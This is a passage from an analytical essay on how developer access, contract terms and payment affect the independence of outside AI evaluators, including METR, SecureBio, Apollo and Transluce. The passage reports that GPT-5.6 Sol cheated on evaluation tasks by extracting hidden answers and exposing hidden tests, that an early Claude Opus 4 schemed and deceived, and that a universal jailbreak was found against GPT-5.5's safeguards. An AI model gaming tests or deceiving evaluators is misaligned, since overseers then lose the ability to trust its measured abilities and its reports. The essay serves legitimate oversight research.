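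However, any company could leave the project without METR announcing it, if it hadn't yet approved the release of its non-public information. A company could therefore have read METR's private report, disliked it and dropped out. Suppose ten developers joined on these terms, two of them had a serious problem, and one of those two left. The public report would show one problem among nine companies instead of two among ten, even though METR had reported honestly on everyone who stayed. There is no sign that any company left, but these terms would have hidden it. A reader who notices that xAI isn't in the report can't tell whether it declined, dropped out or was never invited.

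The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR promised to point out a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. METR said the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and it didn't mark where. It assured readers that, except where it had noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing, but readers can't check this without seeing what the companies removed.

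METR said that its dependence on "strong working relationships with companies" was one reason it offered the silent exit, and that it also made METR slower to contest redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary good practice. It becomes a bias if weak claims that flatter a company stay in, and METR didn't say how it treated those. Readers probably lost more because METR avoided comparing companies. A government or a large customer would want to know which company watched its agents least carefully, and naming that company would have given it a strong reason to improve.

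METR wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations." This is believable, because a company would be unlikely to want METR's main conclusion. METR found that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. But only METR judged whether its omissions mattered, and people who had softened a report without noticing would stand by it just as firmly. METR itself wanted later assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

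### The terms after May

The next assessment went back to the old terms. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about it. METR said so at the top of the post. OpenAI kept this control over publication even though it gave METR fairly good access, including the final version of the model and its raw chain of thought.

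The contrast was greater in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the laptops or other devices OpenAI issued them stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. This time, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

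This arrangement may still have made OpenAI's systems safer. The company told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, though they hadn't checked the fixes. But when a contract keeps findings from the public, even an honest, unpaid evaluator can have a high rate of suppression without choosing to.

### What AEF-1 requires

METR's disclosures partly follow AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio used to report its rushed test of OpenAI's Astra model. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, and Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to December 2025. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators.

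SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it meets each part. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and for another without safety filters, to find out what the model could do if somebody got around them. Its reports state which versions it received, and must also state if the access was too limited to assess something properly.

SecureBio had four business days with Astra, although guidance in the AEF-1 standard often calls for 20. SecureBio couldn't use the standard to get more time, because AEF-1 binds the evaluator and OpenAI controls the release date. SecureBio could have refused to test Astra, but then OpenAI could have released the model without the test.

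Because SecureBio disclosed the short test, readers can discount a reassuring result, but only roughly, since nobody knows the real detection rates. Suppose again that a fifth of new models have a serious problem, and that an evaluator finds 60 per cent of the problems in 20 days but only 30 per cent in four. The chance of a problem after a clean report would then be 9 per cent with the long test and 15 per cent with the short one.

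AEF-1 doesn't ban developers from paying evaluators. Its clause on control requires the evaluator to be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over it. A reader who sees that a report follows AEF-1 therefore still has to look up whether the developer paid for it. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and takes no payment for others. It discloses which assessments were paid for and never accepts money that depends on the results.

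The clause on conflicts of interest requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed" any relevant to the evaluation, so an evaluator can comply without anyone stepping aside. Apollo's own rule is stricter and keeps staff out of evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Evaluators could borrow a compromise from the American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines, which lets a panel member with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

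SecureBio also says that it chooses its own methods and writes its own analysis. It then shows the report to the developer, which can identify confidential business information for removal but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also withholds some material on its own initiative, because a detailed account of how a model helped with dangerous biology could itself be dangerous. Even a completely independent evaluator would therefore publish some reports with gaps.

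### Gaps in the standard

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 is Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He complains that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest and that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI. His best example is the checklist's question about whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past too; *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

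According to Bak-Coleman, a member of the team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no to that question. He cites METR's own list of disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed the talks voluntarily. METR deserves credit for that, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks. He also points out that one of the people credited for the evaluations in the *Frontier Risk Report* had recently worked at OpenAI, one of the four companies assessed, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention this.

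Many of the people who know how to test these models work for developers, so a ban on hiring from developers would leave evaluators short of expertise. Asking about the past four years would put almost no burden on evaluators, and it is hard to see why the forum didn't do it.

Bak-Coleman also notes that the clause on control covers only the developer under assessment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI because of it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, the more likely error would be a false alarm about OpenAI, since Anthropic could gain from a rival's embarrassment.

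He is right that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access, but rewriting the standard wouldn't help much. Evaluators wrote it for evaluators, and it can't require a developer to invite anyone back.

### What "employee-like access" was supposed to mean

On 12 September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access but did not say what level of employee they meant. An intern and a head of safety at the same company have very different access. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published the researchers' letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which said evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments for the company, including their data, tools and workspaces. It also said evaluators should be able to talk candidly with relevant staff, one to one. The letter made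 an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

It also asked developers to let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. A company could ask for redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should be able to go directly to the company's board. They should also have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue even if they embarrassed the company.

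The demand for continued funding goes further than a ban on payments that depend on findings, because it also covers the period after the evaluation. A developer could meet it by signing a long contract that it can't cancel, or by leaving the funding to someone else. Neither would help an evaluator that takes no money, since it stands to lose access instead. The letter's general protection against retaliation should cover loss of access too, though it would be hard to enforce.

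### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Outside evaluators working inside a company also depend on its employees to explain confusing data and point out what the evaluators have missed. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned how they had dealt with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the true reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had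 told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers' letter, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, said he had been careful to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

An OpenAI spokesperson first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns, and said that it had never fired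 anyone for raising them and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It didn't describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher might give METR a document, honestly believing this is part of the job, and still break a company rule. Companies usually keep dismissals private for good reasons, such as protecting the person dismissed. That reason is weaker here, because the researchers have discussed the matter publicly and Korbak's complaint is that nobody gave him any details. Most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, according to thezvi, but those people hadn't seen the evidence either.

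The dismissals could make outside evaluation harder even if OpenAI was justified. Wang wrote that her former colleagues would now think working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid doing it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by publishing the rule on what staff may share with evaluators, without discussing anyone's conduct.

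### OpenAI's November agreements

When defending the dismissals, OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The agreements it signed in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each cover a particular part of its safety work, and their terms differ considerably.

Transluce has published the clearest list of such terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to judge the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's general policy on payment left open whether it would pay Transluce, but Transluce and its staff are taking no money for this pilot. OpenAI provides computing, devices and temporary workspace. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and can read selected tests and a large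 number of transcripts. They can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Apollo's agreement is longer. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
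- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Anyone monitoring a model would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The largest run is a sensible choice, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked it to look good. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

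The terms for Goodfire are the vaguest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises its announcement for promising "deep access" without defining it. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

The table compares the researchers' letter with the two agreements whose terms are best known.

| | Researchers' letter | Apollo | Transluce |
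|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not specified | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | As for senior staff who assess similar risks | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Conversations with staff | Direct and one to one | With staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | With researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Within a time limit and for listed reasons | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
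| Right to describe the limits | Full openness about access and terms | Yes | Yes |

Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so it falls short of what Altman promised. All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from his pledge. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already made a public commitment.

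thezvi welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen four good assessors, but pointed out that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. On the distinction between evaluating and auditing, most of this work is evaluation. Apollo's comes closest to an audit, since it starts from specific claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, describes confirming a developer's claims as one of the main uses of outside assessment. That is useful work, but an assessor who spends four months on four claims has little time to look for a problem that no claim mentions.

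### Who can talk to whom

The strictest terms concern conversations with employees. Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore couldn't warn Apollo in private. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved.

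Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a fair reason for such a rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only half the story, and a company shouldn't have to see gossip published as an official finding. But to ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few people have permission to talk, OpenAI could often guess who said it, and after October that alone might keep some of them quiet.

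None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in which staff discuss their work, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. The messages are also better evidence of what staff thought than answers in an arranged interview, because staff wrote them to each other before any assessor arrived.

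OpenAI also reviews and approves the Transluce staff who will work on site, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are legitimate, but they are broad enough that a company could use them to turn down an assessor it expects to be difficult, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done so.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI says it designed the terms with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality while protecting the integrity of the assessments. It also points out that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

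The concern about security is reasonable, because a person with full access could steal a model or learn how OpenAI trains it. CNA reported that AI companies worry evaluators will take such secrets to competitors, and METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could not responsibly give strangers unrestricted access to its systems just because its chief executive had promised it in a post.

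The need to protect secrets justifies some of OpenAI's restrictions better than others. Company devices, escorts, background checks and a redaction process limited to genuine trade secrets all protect secrets without controlling what an assessor concludes. Requiring approval for every conversation also protects secrets, but it gives OpenAI some control over what the assessors find out. Because the assessors have already agreed to confidentiality, the extra protection seems small relative to that control. Anthropic competes in the same market and has the same kinds of secrets to protect, yet by mid-October it had given METR employee-level access.

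A cooling-off period would help with the worry about competitors. For some months after an assessment, the people who worked on it couldn't take a job with the developer or any of its rivals. This would protect OpenAI's secrets and weaken an assessor's temptation to please a future employer, a conflict that AEF-1's question about current employment doesn't cover. Transluce's published terms don't include a cooling-off period. It would be expensive for assessors, who can earn far more at a developer, and might make recruiting even harder for a small nonprofit.

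### The right to describe the limits

The November agreements make one important improvement on the summer's terms by letting evaluators say more about OpenAI's restrictions. In the pilot that ended in August, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Under the new agreements, Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, even when OpenAI has removed the evidence for them, and Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its findings.

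Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers can't keep a bad finding from it. The public will see less. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company, and those may well include the most capable ones.

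These rights make it harder to mistake a restricted assessment for a thorough one, but they don't supply the missing evidence. If Apollo reports that OpenAI refused an attestation, readers will know that an employee said something the company wouldn't confirm, but not whether it was a misunderstanding or a serious problem. They may assume the worst, which gives OpenAI some reason to refuse rarely.

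Transluce has promised to publish every request it makes for further access, along with OpenAI's answer and the effect on its conclusions. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare what different developers refuse to show. For now, refusals are usually private. Publishing them would put more pressure on developers to agree to requests, though an assessor that hopes to work with a developer again might still hesitate to ask for some kinds of access.

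## What unpaid evaluators have published

Evaluators that take no money from developers have published criticism of them. On 20 October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, METR released a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models the right aims.

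METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also kept some examples out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review is harsher than a quick summary suggests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, covered it under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", and a company could easily accept the second half of that heading. But if a model is safe because it isn't very capable, that is no evidence that the next one, which will probably be more capable, will also be safe.

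METR also told readers that the undisclosed evidence made Anthropic's monitoring look worse. That is more useful than the usual assurance that nothing important is missing, because readers can lower their opinion of the monitoring, even if they can't tell by how much.

Anthropic had already admitted a good deal in its August report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) goes through sections of it, including one on training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and another on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. So METR mostly criticised the argument Anthropic had built on its evidence.

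### Earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times before. The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR saw the report with and without its redactions and judged them justified on balance (METR, 2025).

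Both the report and the review went through several revisions before they came out together in October 2025. The revisions probably improved them, but readers can now see any errors in Anthropic's first draft only where METR's appendix on the process records them. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked in some of its early work, was one of the report's four main authors. Nothing public suggests that this connection affected the review.

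In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. This time it published separate reviews of the 11 February version and the revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March, so readers could see METR's objections even if Anthropic had since dealt with them. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident, but it found several of the report's supporting claims weak.

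The May review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this argument relied on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6 per cent of the sample, as a no.

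METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. METR again published its reviews of the original and the corrected text, and it told readers to rely on its review of the original.

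METR's reviews became more critical over the year, the opposite of what the theory of moral seduction would predict. But Anthropic's models also became more capable, and an argument that was good enough for a weak model may not be good enough for a strong one. METR could therefore have written harsher reviews without changing its standard.

METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time. The simpler explanation is that the risk was low. Nobody has reported Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe, so METR's verdict on that model looks right so far. But an evaluator that wanted to look tough without upsetting anyone could also criticize a company's reasoning and accept its conclusion, because a company can accept that criticism much more easily than a finding that its model is dangerous. The harder test will come when METR believes a model is too dangerous to use and has to say so in public.

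### A model that METR couldn't measure

In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR declined to give a "time horizon", a figure it estimates for many models and that readers had come to expect. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete software tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated on the test tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it included code in its early submissions that revealed the hidden tests it would have to pass.

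The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

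It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it.

Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught this and told METR. METR took this as a good sign about OpenAI, and thought it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as a model systematically seeking power. This reasoning has some merit, because a company that trains its models to hide their reasoning would see fewer problems. But open cheating on a test is much easier to catch than careful deception, so catching Sol's cheating is limited evidence that OpenAI would catch a model that deceives carefully. METR itself warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection.

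METR had to let OpenAI review the post, but said the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR said it did not change any conclusions or soften any wording as a result of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

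R&D World reports that OpenAI's own system card acknowledged that Sol had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, so METR's finding about cheating probably didn't embarrass OpenAI much. It would have been more awkward if METR had found cheating that the system card left out.

These reports also provide rough, preliminary evidence against the accusation that METR goes easy on Anthropic. In June METR praised OpenAI for monitoring its models extensively and sharing what it found. In October it said Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. The comparison is loose because the June report describes a test of a model, the October report criticises a written argument, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the June report.

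### How fast Anthropic is moving

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic supplied internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

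An earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's comparable figure from benchmark scores was 1.9 because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, METR's researchers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they seem to have changed their minds when they saw the data. This counts a little against the suspicion that METR finds whatever its worried donors already believe.

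Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say which of them depended on missing evidence, according to the translated summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR conceded that the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. The redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so an outsider might well have read it differently.

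An evaluator's independence matters most in a report like this one, where most of the evidence is hidden. Because readers can't check the estimate against the data, they have to rely on what they know about METR, and its refusal of fees is one of the few relevant facts they can verify.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The second reason is a good one, but the same details can be both dangerous and commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety. Members of Congress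 could find out by subpoenaing the full report, a suggestion thezvi endorses.

It is hard to say how welcome the finding was to Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before. But its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought the company had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, and crossing it could oblige the company to do more.

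A companion review, published the same day, was less ambiguous. METR had read both the public and private versions of the August risk report, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only an evaluator with access to both versions could have found the difference. This was probably the least welcome thing METR published about Anthropic that year, because it meant the company had given the public a milder picture than its private evidence supported.

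### Safeguards that nobody rechecked

Britain's AI Security Institute is funded by taxpayers and has more technical staff than most nonprofits, but it too depends on developers for access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people using the model for cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on a whole range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not confirm this because it wasn't able to test the final version properly.

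OpenAI relied instead on outside testing campaigns that it arranged itself, which it said had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The safeguards may well have been sound by then, but the testers who reported the good result on the public version were working for OpenAI, and the earlier bad result was for a version it had replaced. A developer that responds to every criticism by making repairs, and then arranges the last test itself, will nearly always have a favourable result to show at release. The evaluator who found the fault would need the right to test the repair to prevent this.

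The table sets the main reports side by side. The judgments of how welcome they were are necessarily rough.

| Report | Main finding | How welcome? | What readers couldn't see | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage, October 2025 | Risk low | Welcome | Redacted passages | Revised its report before publication |
| METR on sabotage, March 2026 | Risk very low; some weak reasoning | Mostly welcome | Redacted passages | Revised its report |
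| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Risk very low; Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Mixed | Some supporting material | Prepared a corrected version |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | No robust measurement; frequent cheating | Mixed | Details of internal incidents | Nothing announced |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Risk probably low; report far from adequate | Unwelcome | Examples that reflected badly on monitoring | Nothing announced |
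| METR on acceleration, November 2026 | Progress about twice as fast | Mixed | Most of the key evidence | Promised its own analysis and new safety measures |
| AI Security Institute on GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak; final safeguards unverified | Unwelcome | Any proper test by the institute of the final version | Changed its safeguards |

The clearest changes were to documents, which are easy to correct. GPT-5.5 is the only case in the table where the developer is known to have changed its safeguards because of the finding. None of these reports is known to have stopped a release.

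### Which reports reach the public

An unpaid evaluator's criticism becomes public only if a developer gives the evaluator access, the two agree on terms that allow publication, and neither withdraws before the evaluator finishes the work. The public usually doesn't learn when one of these steps fails. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for instance, could drop out without METR announcing it.

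Which models METR evaluates depends largely on which developers invite it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations since 2023. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. The list has no report devoted to a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

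All five of METR's reviews of companies' risk reports, including the one from November, are of Anthropic. Anthropic may have received the most criticisms because it publishes more of its reasoning and lets METR see more of the evidence. That explanation is at least as reasonable as concluding that it has the worst safety practices in the industry. If the press and the public punish the companies that METR criticises, a cautious company would be sensible to publish less and invite no reviewers.

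Selection could also work in the other direction, because a developer that expects a bad review has more reason to refuse one. The companies that agree may therefore be those with the fewest problems to hide, and METR's run of "low risk" verdicts could be accurate for Anthropic but a poor guide to the risk from other developers. Someone other than a company's managers could in principle invite the reviewer. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it had not.

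### Critical findings from evaluators who charge

Unpaid evaluators' criticism of developers is weak evidence about the effect of payment unless paid evaluators criticise them less. At least one evaluator that was probably paid has also criticised a developer's model. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and advised against using it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said it had since fixed the underlying fault. Apollo's policy is to ask for a market-rate fee, though the fee in this case isn't on record.

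If Apollo was paid, then a paid evaluator gave Anthropic blunter advice than METR gave in any of the reports above, and Anthropic published it. As with GPT-5.5, though, the criticism concerned a version that the company had already replaced, which makes it much easier to publish. This one case would show that paid evaluators don't always keep quiet, but not how often they do.

Researchers studying sponsored drug trials could compare thousands of results by funder, but AI evaluation has only a few dozen public reports, which cover different models and differ in access and in the questions they address. Two outside groups tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, but even those results can't be compared fairly, because the groups tested different versions and OpenAI hasn't said what it paid its own testers.

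### The missing comparison

Written risk reports would be an easy place to start, because reviewing one takes documents and time but no copy of an unreleased model. Anthropic could give METR the same draft, confidential evidence and deadline as Accenture, which it pays. Each would send its review to a third party before discussing it with Anthropic. The third party would keep both originals so that it could later count the objections missing from the published versions.

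Some of the errors should be planted. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer is a good example to follow, because it was indisputably a mistake and a reviewer either notices it or doesn't. Experts who don't know who wrote each review could then grade the remaining objections for seriousness. This would measure separately how many problems each reviewer found and how many it was willing to publish.

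METR and Accenture differ in much more than payment, however. Accenture sells services built on Claude, and METR's staff have spent years thinking about misalignment. A better study would compare paid and unpaid assessments by the same evaluator, as Duflo and colleagues compared the work of the same audit firms under the old and new systems in Gujarat. SecureBio comes closest to allowing this because it charges for only some of its assessments. Comparing its existing reports would be a useful start, but the companies that pay may differ from those that don't. To avoid that problem, a lottery would have to decide which assessments the developer paid for.

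The study would also have to be fairly large. If evaluators published 80 per cent of the known problems when unpaid and 60 per cent when paid by the developer, researchers would need about 80 problems in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even a gap that large. They would need more if problems in the same report tend to be published or dropped together. With ten problems planted in each draft, the study would require at least 16 reviews in total, more than three times as many as METR has published of Anthropic's risk reports.

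## Proposals for paying evaluators without dependence

Lawmakers and developers are deciding how to pay evaluators without waiting for a study like that. The five main designs are: donations, a common fund, government money, insurance, and fees from developers under outside supervision. They differ most in who can cut off an evaluator's funding. Only some change who picks the evaluator or whether the developer can deny it access, and a safer source of money doesn't by itself make findings easier to check.

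### Donations

A donor can refuse to renew a grant but usually can't take it back halfway through. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) relied on this difference in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of twelve African AI evaluation projects. They counted a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasted, but counted free credits from a technology company as only partly under its control. Projects that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, money or access to models were at most partly independent. By this standard, METR's donations are safer support than its free tokens.

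*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes philanthropy as "unpredictable and insufficient". After METR's recent fundraising, philanthropy is no longer insufficient for the field's best-known evaluator. But it still seems unpredictable, because less famous evaluators might raise far less and the same few donors support several evaluators. Donations would also be an odd way to pay for audits required by law, since charities would be covering the compliance costs of some very rich companies.

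Longer grants from unrelated donors would make evaluators less dependent on any one donor. But the developer would still decide which evaluators to invite and what to show them.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would work with one company only for a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

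If developers paid into a central fund and were assigned assessors, they couldn't choose a lenient assessor or use their fees to reward one. The Gujarat experiment, which also combined a central fund with assigned auditors, gives some reason to expect more honest reports.

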